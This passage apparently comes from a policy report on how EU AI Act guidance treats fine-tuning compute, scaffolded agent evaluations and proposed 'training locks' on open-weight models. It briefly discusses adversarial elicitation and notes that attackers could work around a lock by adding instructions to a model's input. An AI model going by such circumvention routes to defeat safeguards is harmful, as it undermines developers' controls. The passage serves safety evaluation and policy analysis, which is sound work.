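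Agentic fine-tuning usually falls far below that threshold. If a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 70,000 trajectories of 50,000 tokens each would add 3.5 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the amount needed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding.

Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so the compute test doesn't apply to it. A company that sells the resulting agent may still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The guidelines also let developers who distil a model leave the compute used to train the teacher model out of their total.

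The rules for evaluation take scaffolds much more seriously. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code of practice and covers models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to do at least two things when they test what a model can do:

- match the ability of relevant attackers to draw out the model's capabilities
- match the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model

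Signatories also agree to consider the software around the model and the computing power available during use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A developer who relied on a training lock would have to test it against attacks, including fine-tuning. A fair evaluation of a locked open release would also include good scaffolds, external memory and many attempts per task, since the lock blocks none of them.

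The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight leading developers had reported. Its examples of varying the computing power used in tests include flexible token limits in hacking evaluations and pass@5 results in chemical and biological risk evaluations.

Many small models fall outside these commitments. The law presumes systemic risk above a threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations, although the Commission can also designate models below it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a 9-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 185 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than a small model needs before it can be a useful agent.

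### The cost of locking a model

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues give independent safety research on DeepSeek R1 as an example. Some of the most informative safety tests involve training, because a tester has to fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. When they wrote their review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. A lock would make it harder for outside researchers to run these tests themselves. Developers could give trusted researchers an unlocked copy, but if it leaked, others could train the model too.

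A training lock would also stop honest users from training a harmful habit out of a released model, and the developer couldn't recall the copies already in circulation. Users could still add instructions or rules to the model's input, which is also how an attacker would work around the lock. Such additions might be enough for repetitive jobs, but a company that needed a small model to learn an unfamiliar kind of work would have to find an unlocked one.

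Developers who use a training lock may also lose a legal exemption in Europe. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties. To qualify, they must grant the right to modify the model and publish the weights in a format that makes modification possible. A developer could grant that right in the licence but use a lock that makes it nearly useless. The European Commission's guidelines don't mention training locks, so it is unclear whether the release would still be exempt.
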